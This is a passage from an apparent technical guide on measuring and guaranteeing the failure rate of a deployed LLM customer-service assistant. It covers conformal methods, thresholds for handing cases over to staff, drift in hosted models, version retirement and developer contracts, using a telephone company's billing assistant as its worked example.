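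A developer can test the assumption by leaving out one deployment at a time. It hides one customer's measured failure rate, predicts it from all the others, and checks whether the prediction interval contains it. Zhou and colleagues' tests on whole benchmarks follow the same logic. Each deployment counts as one test, so by the zero-failure rule, a developer would need 59 deployments without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that its intervals miss less than 5% of the time. A developer with five large customers can't show this, even with a million labelled conversations from each.

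The company can also compare its own labels with the developer's prediction, but a small sample is a weak check. Under the prior of 3% worth 100 cases, three or more failures in 30 conversations would occur about 8% of the time, so the company's three failures are only mildly surprising. Suppose it decides to distrust the prior if it sees four or more failures, which would happen less than 3% of the time if the prior were right. A company with a true failure rate of 10% would still see three or fewer about 65% of the time, and would then keep a prior that badly understates its failures.

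The company can make a closer comparison by checking each kind of dispute separately. If the assistant fails on cancelled contracts twice as often as the developer's results imply but performs as expected on the other kinds, the company can keep the developer's figures for those and collect its own labels for cancelled contracts.

Reweighting old results works only if somebody has recorded the feature that matters. Burnell and colleagues describe an AI system for breast cancer screening that was better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found. The researchers couldn't easily explain those errors. If nobody knows which feature causes the failures, nobody can reweight by it, and a hospital with more of those cases would get a misleading estimate from any method that relies on old results.

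The developer's records may also be a biased sample of deployments. A customer whose assistant performed badly may have cancelled the project before measuring anything, and one with poor results has little reason to share them. Both the average failure rate and the spread between deployments would look smaller than they are, so the prior would be too optimistic and the company would give it too much weight. Testing the prior by leaving out one deployment at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because the failed projects are missing from that test too.

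## Guarantees that let the model decline or hand over a case

The methods so far only estimate how often a finished assistant fails. If the 95% upper bound is 4%, the telephone company learns that the assistant isn't ready. The company can control the failure rate by letting the assistant handle only the conversations it is likely to get right and passing the rest to staff. An assistant that fails too often over all disputes may still meet the 2.5% limit on two thirds of them.

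### Confidence scores and thresholds

A *confidence score* is a number that should be higher when an answer is more likely to be right. It may be the probability the model assigned to its answer, a percentage the model states when asked, or the share of repeated attempts that agree. The assistant handles a case if the score *s* is at least a threshold *τ*, and hands it over otherwise. The result has two parts:

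$$\text{share handled} = P(s \ge \tau) \qquad\qquad \text{failure rate among handled cases} = P(\text{failure} \mid s \ge \tau)$$

(Researchers usually call the share handled "coverage", but it has nothing to do with the coverage of confidence intervals.)

In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) measured this trade for *typed decision models*, which read a text, a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option. They compared Jev, which is available only through its vendor's interface, with several versions of Laya, whose weights are public. The models had to choose which of five options described what a user was asking for. Jev got 53 of 1,000 Portuguese requests wrong. Handing over the tenth of requests on which it was least confident removed 32 of these errors, or about 3 handovers per error avoided. The next tenth took about 6 handovers per error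 avoided, and handing over more than that brought almost no further gain.

A threshold works as long as the score ranks cases well, so that failures tend to get low scores. *Calibration*, the match between predicted and actual success rates, matters if the company wants to derive the threshold from costs. If a wrong answer costs *C*ₑ and a handover costs *C*ᵣ, the cheapest rule is to let the model handle a case when its probability of being right exceeds 1 − *C*ᵣ/*C*ₑ. If a wrong answer costs ten times as much as a handover, the threshold is 0.9. For one badly calibrated version of Laya, this rule cost the equivalent of 0.99 handovers per request, compared with 0.79 after Brom and Weigang recalibrated the scores.

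Two models with nearly the same accuracy can require very different amounts of human work. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits, such as checking whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system reported its confidence, and the audits with the lowest confidence went to a human reviewer. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of audits and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. For the systems to qualify for a target of 76%, humans had to review 39.2% of audits with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5.

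These figures assume that reviewers are right 90% of the time, so no threshold could have raised the combined accuracy above 90%. The telephone company's staff also make mistakes, which a claim about the conversations the assistant handles doesn't cover.

### Conformal prediction and conformal risk control

A *calibration sample* is a set of labelled cases used to set the threshold. Choosing the lowest threshold at which the sample's failure rate is within the limit leaves the true rate above the limit about half the time, because the sample only just meets the limit at that threshold. Conformal methods, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s, correct for this in different ways.

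*Conformal prediction* returns a set of possible answers instead of one. Suppose the assistant must identify which charge on a bill the customer is disputing. For each of 400 labelled conversations, the company scores how poorly the correct charge fitted, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave it. The 391st smallest score becomes the cutoff. In a new conversation, the assistant keeps every charge whose score is no higher than the cutoff. If the new conversation is a random draw like the others, the score of its correct charge is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking, so the assistant keeps that charge with a probability of at least 391/401, or 97.5%.

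The set contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − *α*, averaged over calibration samples and new cases. This guarantee requires only that the cases be *exchangeable*, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely. It holds however bad the model is, but a bad model produces large sets.

Samani and Atkeson describe a robot planner, KnowNo, that uses such sets to decide when to ask for help. The robot acts if only one action remains in the set and otherwise asks the user to choose. The billing assistant could do the same with disputed charges. However, the 2.5% error limit applies to all conversations, including those in which the assistant asks. If only 30% of the sets contained a single charge and all the errors were among them, the assistant could be wrong in up to 8.3% of the conversations it handled without asking.

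Free-text answers don't come from a list, so the company needs a more general method. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, replace "the set misses the answer" with any bounded loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. For the assistant, the loss could be 1 if it handles a conversation and fails seriously, and 0 otherwise. The company then chooses the least strict threshold that satisfies

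$$\frac{\text{failures among handled calibration cases} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 400 conversations and a limit of 2.5%, this allows nine failures. If the cases are exchangeable and the loss is monotone, the expected loss on the next case, again averaged over calibration samples and new cases, is guaranteed to be at most *α*.

This is weaker than the company's claim. The 2.5% is a share of all conversations, so if the assistant handles 65% of them, its failure rate on those could be 3.8%. The guarantee is also an average over calibration samples, and the company has only one. If the assistant fails often enough for the threshold to matter, about 46% of samples would produce a threshold that lets through more than 2.5%. (This is the chance of nine or fewer failures in 400 conversations when the true rate is exactly 2.5%.)

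The company can't simply use the failure rate among handled cases as the loss. Lowering the threshold adds both good and bad conversations, so this rate can fall as well as rise. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the loss isn't monotone, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) traces the original guarantee to stability. Monotone losses are one way to achieve stability, so other stable procedures can have guarantees too.

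Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, construct an example in which the failure rate among handled cases exceeds the limit set under an earlier method, even with independent draws. Their replacement starts from a strict threshold shown to be safe on separate data, then lowers it by a limited number of steps. It controls the failure rate among handled cases, but still only on average over calibration samples. If the failure rate at the starting threshold is only slightly below the limit, the method may lower the threshold little or not at all.

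### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) provides a guarantee that fits the company's claim. With probability at least 1 − *δ* over the draw of the calibration sample, the true failure rate at the chosen threshold is at most *α*. The calibration cases must be independent draws from the same distribution as future cases, and the company must list the candidate thresholds before it sees the results. The guarantee holds even if the loss isn't monotone or the score is poor.

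The procedure tests each threshold as a hypothesis. To test the failure rate among handled cases, the company applies the exact binomial bound used for sample sizes to only the conversations that pass the threshold. It starts with the strictest threshold, moves to the next strictest as long as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is at most 2.5%, and stops at the first threshold that fails.

Suppose the company labels 400 conversations, one per customer, and finds 10 serious failures. Over all 400 the upper bound is 4.2%, so the assistant can't handle everything. These are the invented results for five thresholds:

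| Threshold | Conversations handled | Serious failures | 95% upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 150 | 0 | 2.0% | Passes |
| 0.95 | 210 | 1 | 2.2% | Passes |
| 0.90 | 260 | 2 | 2.4% | Passes |
| 0.80 | 300 | 4 | 3.0% | Fails, so testing stops |
| 0.70 | 380 | 4 | 2.4% | Not tested |

The company sets the threshold at 0.90. It can claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2.5% of the conversations the assistant handles will end in a serious failure. The assistant handles about 65% of conversations, so if the company has 10,000 a month, its staff must deal with about 3,500.

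The 0.70 threshold would have passed, because the 80 conversations it adds happen to include no failures, but the company can't skip a failed test to reach it. The fixed order keeps the risk of error at 5%. The procedure can approve a bad threshold only if it passes the earliest bad one on the list, and that test wrongly passes it at most 5% of the time. To choose freely among the five thresholds, the company could divide the 5% by five and test each at 99% confidence (the Bonferroni correction), but then none would pass.

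Under the zero-failure rule, the strictest threshold must let through at least 119 conversations. A single label can also change the result. If a reviewer had found a third failure among the 260, the bound would be 3.0%, and the company would have to go back to 0.95 and hand over almost half of its conversations.

The example gives each conversation one score, but a real assistant has to decide before every reply whether to hand over. It could score each draft and hand over the conversation at the first score below the threshold. The claim would then not cover a serious failure in an earlier reply unless the company counted it separately. Replaying saved transcripts shows what would happen up to the handover at any threshold, but not how the customer and the member of staff would have continued.

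Brom and Weigang compared Learn then Test with the obvious rule by drawing thousands of calibration samples from their labelled requests. They counted how often each rule chose a threshold at which accuracy was below the target. These are four of the results with 1,000 calibration cases:

| Model and language | Target accuracy | Obvious rule: share handled | Obvious rule: bad threshold | Learn then Test: share handled | Learn then Test: bad threshold |
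|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Portuguese | 95% | 99.3% | 41.6% | 97.4% | 2.9% |
| Jev, Portuguese | 99% | 84.8% | 38.6% | 33.8% | 1.4% |
| Laya, further trained on similar requests, Portuguese | 99% | 95.3% | 40.8% | 85.1% | 1.9% |
| Laya English, English | 99% | 50.3% | 53.3% | 5.6% | 1.1% |

In 147 of 190 such evaluations, the obvious rule chose a bad threshold clearly more than 5% of the time, while Learn then Test did so in none. At a target of 95%, the guarantee caused almost no reduction in the share of cases Jev handled. At 99%, it reduced that share from 85% to 34%, so a buyer who had seen only the 95% result could not have known how much a stricter guarantee would reduce it.

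### Groups and individuals behind the average

All of these guarantees are averages over cases. Suppose 3% of the assistant's conversations concern cancelled contracts, and it fails seriously on 40% of those but on only 0.5% of the others. Its overall failure rate is 1.7%, so the claim holds, although the assistant serves customers with cancelled contracts badly. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example, in which a doctor's predictions could be accurate for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25.

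The company can set a separate threshold for each kind of dispute, but each kind needs at least 119 handled calibration conversations. For rare kinds, such as cancelled contracts, the company would again have to sample more heavily. This becomes impractical with many groups. When Brom and Weigang set a threshold for each of 59 kinds of request, each kind had about 17 calibration cases. With a target of 99%, thresholds chosen by the observed rate missed the target in 34% to 85% of trials. A rule that required a confidence bound let the model decide no cases.

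Customers would prefer a guarantee for their own case, but no method can give a useful one without further assumptions. If every case has its own combination of continuous features, the calibration sample contains no exact match for the customer's case, and behaviour could change suddenly at that point. Barber and colleagues restate earlier proofs that a method with such a guarantee must produce prediction intervals of infinite average length, which would be equivalent to the assistant handing over every case.

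They also show that limiting the guarantee to groups above a certain size barely helps. A method whose guarantee holds for every group making up at least 10% of cases can do essentially no better than one that meets a much stricter guarantee on average across all cases. By the same arithmetic, an overall failure rate of 0.25% ensures that no group making up a tenth of handled conversations fails more than 2.5% of the time. But the company would need 1,197 handled conversations without a failure to establish that overall rate.

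Guarantees are more practical for a limited set of groups chosen in advance. The company could define groups by kind of dispute, language and age band, for example, but the guarantees wouldn't cover a badly served group that nobody had thought of.

### Scores that don't separate good answers from bad

If the confidence score is a random number, no threshold changes the failure rate. If the assistant fails on 5% of all disputes, it also fails on 5% of those it handles, and at least 95% of the time Learn then Test will approve no threshold. The guarantee is still valid then, but the assistant handles no disputes.

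Better scores can therefore matter as much as a better model. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested Qwen-7B, a small open model, on a benchmark of science questions called ARC-Challenge. At an error rate of 10%, the model could answer 0.9% of the questions using a score based on the average likelihood of its answer, and 46.3% using a score from asking the model to check its own answer. On another benchmark, TruthfulQA, self-checking helped much less, and a different likelihood score did better. The company therefore has to compare scores on its own disputes, using separate labels from those that will set the final threshold.

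No score can make up for missing information. If a customer with two contracts writes "please cancel my contract", and the account doesn't show which one they mean, even the best guess may be right only half the time. Brom and Weigang prove that every rule for choosing which cases to handle has such a limit on its accuracy. The company can raise the limit by giving the assistant more information, or by asking it an easier question, such as whether the customer wants to cancel anything.

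### Requests unlike the calibration sample

The guarantees also fail if new requests differ from the calibration sample, and the difference doesn't have to be large. Brom and Weigang set thresholds on cleanly written text to guarantee 95% accuracy, then added typing errors and removed accents and punctuation. The further-trained Laya's accuracy on Portuguese requests fell from 97.3% to 93.9%, and none of the thresholds they had set met the guarantee. When they set Jev's thresholds on English requests, the guarantee held in only 8 of 51 other languages and regional versions.

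Even on new requests from the same data set, Laya's accuracy was 96.5% instead of 97.5%, and thresholds chosen with Learn then Test for a 99% guarantee failed 30% of the time.

High confidence did not protect the model's decisions from typos. A single typo, chosen by a search for the most damaging one, changed 27.5% of the further-trained Laya's decisions on 200 Portuguese requests. In half of the decisions that one or more typos changed, the model had originally given its answer a probability of at least 0.9999.

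A company that calibrates on disputes typed into its website therefore can't assume that the threshold will work for messages sent from phones. It should draw the calibration sample from all the channels and languages the assistant will serve, and leave the spelling mistakes in. (Requests can also change after launch, which calls for repeated checks.)

### When to trust an automated judge

The same approach can decide which cases an automated judge should score and which should go to a person. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) asked automated judges to choose the better of two summaries and aimed for 90% agreement with people. GPT-4, the strongest judge they used, never reached that target when it judged every pair. The judges were overconfident, and GPT-4's stated confidence was little better than chance at separating verdicts that people agreed with from those they didn't.

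They got a better confidence score by showing the judge examples of several people's past choices, one person at a time, and measuring how much the resulting verdicts agreed. A cheap judge assessed each pair first, and a stronger one took over if the cheap judge's confidence fell below a threshold. They set the thresholds by testing in a fixed order on 500 labelled pairs, with a permitted error of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the method met the 90% target 90.8% of the time and judged 55.7% of the pairs. When they set GPT-4's threshold by the observed agreement instead, it judged slightly more pairs, 57.7%, but met the target only 47.5% of the time.

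These models are now old, but the method works with any judge. However, the method wouldn't give the telephone company a failure rate, because the judge skips the cases that are hard for it to assess, and the assistant may well fail more often on those. The company would still need people to label a sample of the skipped cases. Prediction-powered inference is more useful for estimating an average.

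### What the developer and the deployer can supply

The developer controls whether a deployer gets a usable score. Jev's interface rounds probabilities to two decimals, and about three quarters of its answers have a probability of exactly 1.00. In Brom and Weigang's Portuguese test, 724 of 728 such answers were right. No threshold can separate the four wrong answers from the rest, because all 728 have the same score. Stated confidence can be just as coarse. Across 750 audits, Chatrath and colleagues found only 5 distinct values from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 from GPT-5.4-mini. A deployer that wants to hand over 10% of its cases may be able to choose only between 2% and 40%.

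Developers can also train a model to decline questions by itself. In preliminary experiments in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), a model trained this way made fewer errors than the original model did with a threshold set so that both answered the same share of questions. But the trained model has one fixed answer rate, which is hard to change through instructions. A hospital and a telephone company would get the same balance between errors and refusals, although they need different ones. Each could choose its own balance by setting a threshold on a score instead.

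A developer could also publish how the error rate on standard test suites falls as the model hands over more cases. This would help a deployer choose a model, but the deployer couldn't use it to set a threshold. Like the labels for prediction-powered inference, the calibration cases have to come from the telephone company's own deployment. Labelling 400 conversations at six minutes each takes 40 hours.

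The company could get the developer's help without sharing those conversations. Learn then Test needs only each conversation's confidence score and whether it failed. The company could send 400 such pairs, without any customer's words or account details, and the developer could calculate the threshold from them. The developer would still have to trust the company to have drawn the conversations at random and labelled them correctly.

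## How long an estimate stays valid

A failure rate measured in March may not hold for the billing assistant later. Zhao would therefore give every reliability claim a period of validity and limits on how much can change before the claim lapses. A change in the service configuration, the operational profile, or the rubric or judge can invalidate a claim. Any of these changes can cause the same jump in the measured failure rate, but each needs a different repair.

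### Three changes to the billing assistant

Suppose the developer adds a safety filter and the assistant starts refusing questions about debt. The telephone company would notice the refusals in billing disputes before the developer did, but wouldn't know that the filter caused them. Something similar happened in August and September 2025, when bugs lowered the quality of some answers from Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 although the models' names stayed the same. According to Anthropic's notice about the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), users' reports helped isolate the bugs. InfoQ (2025) reports that one of them affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour.

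Changes outside the model can have the same effect. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding tool to three changes in Anthropic's own products. The interface through which other companies use the model was unaffected. The telephone company could likewise make its assistant less reliable by rewriting the assistant's instructions, and only the company could connect the edit with the failures.

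The operational profile changes if, for example, the company raises its cancellation charge and disputes about cancelled contracts go from 5% to 15% of the total. The company can see this in its own records, but the developer normally can't.

The third case is a new judge. If the company's automated judge runs on a hosted model and the company moves to the next version, the measured failure rate may jump even though the assistant hasn't changed. The company will see the jump first and may well blame the assistant. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, measured such a jump in models that review conference papers. With the same prompt and the same 183 randomly drawn papers, the share rated on the accept side was 52 percentage points lower with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 4.6. In a smaller sample, there was still a gap of 79 points when both versions were told that about 30% of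 papers are accepted. But the two versions' rankings of 57 papers had a correlation of 0.73, so they agreed much more on the order of the papers than on the pass mark.

The company can fix this with little work if it has kept its old transcripts and human labels. Those labels don't depend on the judge, so the company can run the new judge on the same transcripts and measure the new bias without any more human review. A new rubric takes more work. If the company decides that a vague promise of a refund now counts as a serious failure, reviewers have to reread every labelled transcript that the new rule might affect.

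### Hosted models that change under one name

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) first drew wide attention to changes in hosted models. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task. The March and June models were openly different versions, so the study shows that an update can greatly change accuracy, but not that a developer changed a fixed version.

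In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 *endpoints* (each is one model served by one provider) for over four months to look for unannounced changes. Every hour they sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the first piece of its answer. Because these probabilities fluctuate a little, they looked for lasting shifts in the average. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host for others, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

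*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) takes a similar approach with inexpensive endpoints and reports lasting changes on 8 of 53 within 23 days. According to a public changelog, one change occurred because the host, Together AI, had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different one. The other changes may have been harmless, since both methods can detect tiny adjustments to a model but don't measure whether its answers got worse.

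The best evidence on a leading developer's fixed version comes from *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026). In September 2025 and again a year later, Facchini asked the same dated version of GPT-4.1 to decide how much to invest in a start-up, with 5,400 requests each time. Both years used the same set of prompts, which differed from one another only in the founder's name and university. The extra money for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and a premium for French names disappeared. The nine effects under study differed significantly between the two years as a group, but no single effect did under the strictest test. The 2025 data also lack a record of which model the server actually used. This is reasonable evidence that the behaviour changed, but it can't show why.

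A change of this kind may not affect an overall score. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested one hosted model in June and August and found that one measure of bias halved while a related one stayed exactly the same. The telephone company should track each kind of dispute separately, because a rise in failures on cancelled contracts could offset an improvement on late fees.

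### Pinned versions and retirement dates

Many developers offer *pinned* names, which are meant to refer to one fixed version, and general names that move to newer versions. A deployer that wants a stable estimate should use a pinned name, but the promise behind it is limited. Facchini read the documentation of six companies in October 2026 and found that only Anthropic promised a fixed model without restrictions. Even that promise did not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. According to OpenAI's documentation, changes to infrastructure a few times a year could alter the same model's output. Soto Valero (2026) likewise writes in *Your Model Is a Dependency* that deployers can pin a model's name but not the computation behind it.

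Developers also retire pinned versions. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialised variants, but previews may get only two weeks. Safety or compliance requirements can shorten these periods. According to its *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models and gives each current model an earliest retirement date, usually a year after release.

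| Company | Minimum notice for standard models | A recent case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months |
| Google | None stated | Gemini 3.7 Flash: redirected to 3.8 eight weeks after release |
| Together AI (host) | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | DeepSeek-V3.1: only a removal date |

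Cloud companies that resell Claude can set their own dates, so the telephone company has to check the schedule of the one it buys from.

A deployer is more likely to keep relying on an outdated estimate after a redirect than after a retirement. Requests to a retired Claude model fail with an error, which the telephone company would notice within minutes. After Google's redirect, requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash still got answers, but from another model that the deployer might never have tested. Google announced the change in its changelog, but nothing in the answers showed it.

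A deployer can avoid both by running an open-weight model on its own computers, where it decides when anything changes. Renting the same model from a host doesn't give it that control, as Chauvin and colleagues' results show.

### Comparing two versions on the same disputes

When a replacement arrives, the company can run the old and new versions on the same disputes. Suppose it does this with 600 disputes, one per customer, and reviewers label both sets of conversations without knowing which version produced them. These are invented results:

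| | New version: serious failure | New version: no serious failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version: serious failure** | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| **Old version: no serious failure** | 10 | 584 | 594 |
| **Total** | 14 | 586 | 600 |

The versions got the same verdict on 588 disputes, which reveal nothing about which is better. Of the 12 disputes where the verdict changed, 10 got worse. If the versions were equally reliable, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of 10 or more getting worse would be

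$$\frac{\binom{12}{10}+\binom{12}{11}+\binom{12}{12}}{2^{12}} = \frac{79}{4096} \approx 1.9\%$$

The new version is probably less reliable, by an estimated 1.3 percentage points with a standard error of 0.57 points. If the company tested each version on different disputes, it would need about 990 per version instead of 600 to match that precision.

The new version also doesn't support the 2.5% claim. Its measured failure rate is 2.3%, but the 95% upper bound is 3.6%, compared with 2.0% for the old version. The company should keep the old version while it can, and either improve the instructions for the new one or test another model.

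Pairing is less useful for renewing the 2.5% claim. If the company has a much larger set of old results, it can treat them like an automated judge's scores and correct them with the 600 paired disputes. But the two versions failed on mostly different disputes, so the old results would reduce the number of new labels needed by at most 18%. The reduction would be larger if the new version usually failed where the old one did.

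A new model can also score higher overall but do worse on some problems. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran successive GPT models 50 times on each of 900 benchmark items. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on 100 hard mathematics problems rose by 7.3 points. The success rate rose reliably, by at least 20 points, on 17 of the problems and fell by at least as much on 6.

The measured change also depended on the scoring rule. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 points under a looser rule that allowed differences in format. A customer might not notice a change in format, but it could break a program that reads the assistant's answers to decide when to call a member of staff.

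Because answers vary from run to run, some of the 12 changed verdicts in the example are probably due to chance. The overall comparison of the two versions accounts for this, but it can't show which disputes really got worse. Before deciding that the new version handles cancelled contracts badly, the company should run those disputes several more times on both versions.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that run such checks and block an update until someone has reviewed any violation. A gate only covers updates that the company chooses to install. The developer can also change a model without changing its name, so the company has to keep checking the live service too.

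### When customers' requests change

If the mix of known disputes is the only thing that has changed, the company can reweight its old results without labelling anything. For example, if company A's mix changed to match company B's, company A's estimate would rise from 2.2% to 4.1%.

Reweighting can't help with a new kind of dispute, because there are no old results to weight. Suppose company A starts selling satellite internet, and 4% of its disputes now concern the new service. The other 96% contribute 2.1 percentage points to the failure rate. The new disputes could add between 0 and 4 points, so the total could be between 2.1% and 6.1%. Leaving out the new disputes would give a precise estimate, but it wouldn't cover the satellite service. The company can send all the new disputes to staff until reviewers have labelled enough of them to estimate their failure rate.

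An outdated estimate is harder to notice when customers make the same requests but the correct answers change. Suppose the company extends its grace period for late payments from 5 days to 14. Customers still ask "why am I paying a late fee?" as often as before, so the weights don't change and company A's reweighted estimate stays at 2.2%. But if the assistant still applies the old rule and its failure rate on late-fee disputes rises from 2% to 30%, its true overall failure rate is 9.2%.

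The old test suite would still count answers that follow the old rule as correct, so an assistant that had learned the new rule would appear to have gotten worse. The company has to rewrite or remove the affected cases whenever a policy changes, and its billing department should tell the people who maintain the suite before the change takes effect.

### Auditing the live service

Reviewers can also label a random sample of live conversations, which takes about five hours a week for 50 conversations. But the company will want to check the results every week, and an ordinary 95% bound is designed for a single check. If the company kept recalculating the bound forever, it would almost certainly be wrong at some point.

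*Always-valid* methods limit the total risk over all looks. One such method works like a bet against the claim that the failure rate is at most 2.5%. The company starts with 1 point, doubles its points after each serious failure, and multiplies them by 0.95/0.975, or about 0.974, after each conversation without one. After *n* conversations with *k* failures, it has

$$\text{points} = \left(\frac{0.05}{0.025}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.95}{0.975}\right)^{n-k}$$

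The two fractions compare a failure rate of 5% with one of 2.5%. If the true rate is exactly 2.5%, the points stay the same on average, since 0.025 × 2 + 0.975 × (0.95/0.975) = 1. If the rate is lower, they shrink on average. In either case, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, by a theorem that Jean Ville proved in 1939. The company can therefore check the total after every conversation and raise an alarm at 20 points. With 8 failures in the first 120 conversations, it would have 14 points and no alarm, but 9 failures in the first 130 would give it 22 points and trigger the alarm.

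The company can also bet in the other direction, to show that the rate is below 2.5%. If it compares 2.5% with a rate of 1%, it needs 197 conversations if none fail, or 258 if one does. A test with the number of conversations set in advance needs 119 or 188. The bet needs more because it lets the company stop at any time.

A long period of good performance delays the alarm. After a year at a failure rate of 1%, the company would have almost no points left, and if the rate then rose to 5%, the alarm would go off only after roughly 5,000 more labelled conversations. The company can avoid this by resetting its total to 1 point every quarter, which limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% per quarter. If an automated judge supplied the verdicts, conversations it wrongly marked as failures could bring the total to 20.

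### Signals that call for a new test

Even a fresh audit is slow to detect a rise in failures. If the failure rate rises to 5%, the alarm goes off after a little over 300 labelled conversations on average, which takes six to seven weeks at 50 a week. In that time, a company with 10,000 conversations a month would have about 750 serious failures.

The company can also watch cheaper signals and run a paired test sooner if they change. These include the share of each kind of dispute, the share of conversations passed to staff and the share that its judge flags. It can also send the model regular probes like those of Chauvin and colleagues, which would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices. Those probes use the probabilities a model assigns to its outputs, but only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers,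 returned them. The later method doesn't need these probabilities, but it requires setting the model's randomness to its minimum. Anthropic has removed that setting from the latest version of its interface, so the method wouldn't work there in its standard form.

A developer could spare deployers most of this work by attaching a version number to every answer and changing it whenever the model, filters or serving software changed. Facchini recommends that every response identify the model version that produced it. A deployer would still have to find out how each change affected its own failure rate, but it would know when to check.

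Some triggers need no monitoring because their dates are known. The company can schedule the test in advance for an edit to the instructions, a new policy or a retirement notice. For an assistant built on Claude Opus 4.5, any estimate made on Anthropic's own platform expires by January 22, 2027, however well the assistant is working.

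## What developers can promise, and what contracts and laws ask

The telephone company could skip much of this testing if the developer promised it a failure rate. But there is a serious argument that no developer of a general-purpose model can credibly make that promise, even though developers already publish benchmark scores for most new models.

### The argument against developers' estimates

The argument has three premises:

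1. A model's failure rate in one use depends on the operational profile, the service configuration and the definition of failure.
2. When a developer releases a general-purpose model, it doesn't know any of these for the uses to come.
3. A promise about unknown conditions isn't credible.

If all three are true, a developer can't credibly promise any deployer a failure rate.

Failure rates clearly do depend on the use. In the earlier example, the same assistant fails in 2.2% of conversations at company A and 4.1% at company B, only because the companies receive different disputes. A developer could get around this by promising the rate for the worst kind of request. Since a failure rate is a weighted average over kinds of request,

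$$\sum_x P(x)\,F(x) \le \max_x F(x)$$

If the model failed on at most 2% of every kind of case, its overall failure rate could not exceed 2% for any mix of cases. But the assistant fails on 20% of cancelled contracts, so the developer could promise the two companies only a failure rate of at most 20%, which is no use to either. Even that promise would hold only for the configuration the developer had tested.

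The developer can learn most of what it needs to know about the use by the time the contract is signed. The telephone company can describe its mix of disputes, send its instructions and policy documents, and explain what it counts as a serious failure. The remaining problem is the cost of testing. Suppose the company pays the developer $0.05 per conversation for 10,000 conversations a month, or $6,000 a year. The test of 470 conversations described earlier takes 47 hours of reviewing. At $40 an hour, that costs $1,880, almost a third of what the company pays the developer in a year. A developer might do this for its largest customers or for a separate fee, but is unlikely to do it for every customer.

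A promise can state its own conditions, so the premise that unknown conditions rule out a credible promise is the weakest one. For example, the developer could promise company A a failure rate of at most 2.5% as long as late fees stay at 25% of its disputes and cancelled contracts make up no more than 6.5%. At that limit, the failure rate would be 0.685 × 1% + 0.25 × 2% + 0.065 × 20%, or about 2.5%. Company B, where cancelled contracts make up 15% of disputes, could see that the promise doesn't cover it. The acceptance test that Musa and Ackerman described in 1989 uses the same idea, since the customer and the supplier first agree on a profile.

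Conditions also make a promise less valuable. If cancelled contracts rose to 15% of company A's disputes, the failure rate would rise and the promise would no longer apply. The developer has to leave a margin for error too, because it estimated the 1%, 2% and 20% from samples.

The argument is therefore against publishing a single failure rate for everyone at release. It doesn't rule out a later promise to one customer about a use that the developer and the customer have both described.

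### Who holds which information

A promise to one customer requires information from both sides:

| Information | Developer | Telephone company |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of disputes | Could estimate it from traffic, if the contract allows | Has it in its records |
| Instructions, documents and tools | Processes some of them, but can't tell which are out of date | Controls them |
| What counts as a serious failure | Knows only if the company explains it | Decides |
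| Correct answer to each dispute | Doesn't know | Can look it up in its billing system |
| Changes to the model, filters and servers | Knows | Knows only what the developer announces |
| Results from other deployments | Has some | Has none |

The developer's servers process every conversation, but contracts restrict its ability to measure the failure rate on its own. Under its services agreement (the May 2025 version), OpenAI may use a business customer's content only as needed to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. It needs the customer's explicit consent to use that content to develop or improve its services. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid the company to train models on customers' content and treat that content as confidential. Both contracts would probably allow the developer to measure the telephone company's failure rate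 at that company's request, but probably not to read its conversations to compile failure statistics for other buyers.

Transcripts also leave out much of what a reviewer needs. The developer can see that a customer asked about a late fee and that the assistant explained it, but not whether the customer owed the fee.

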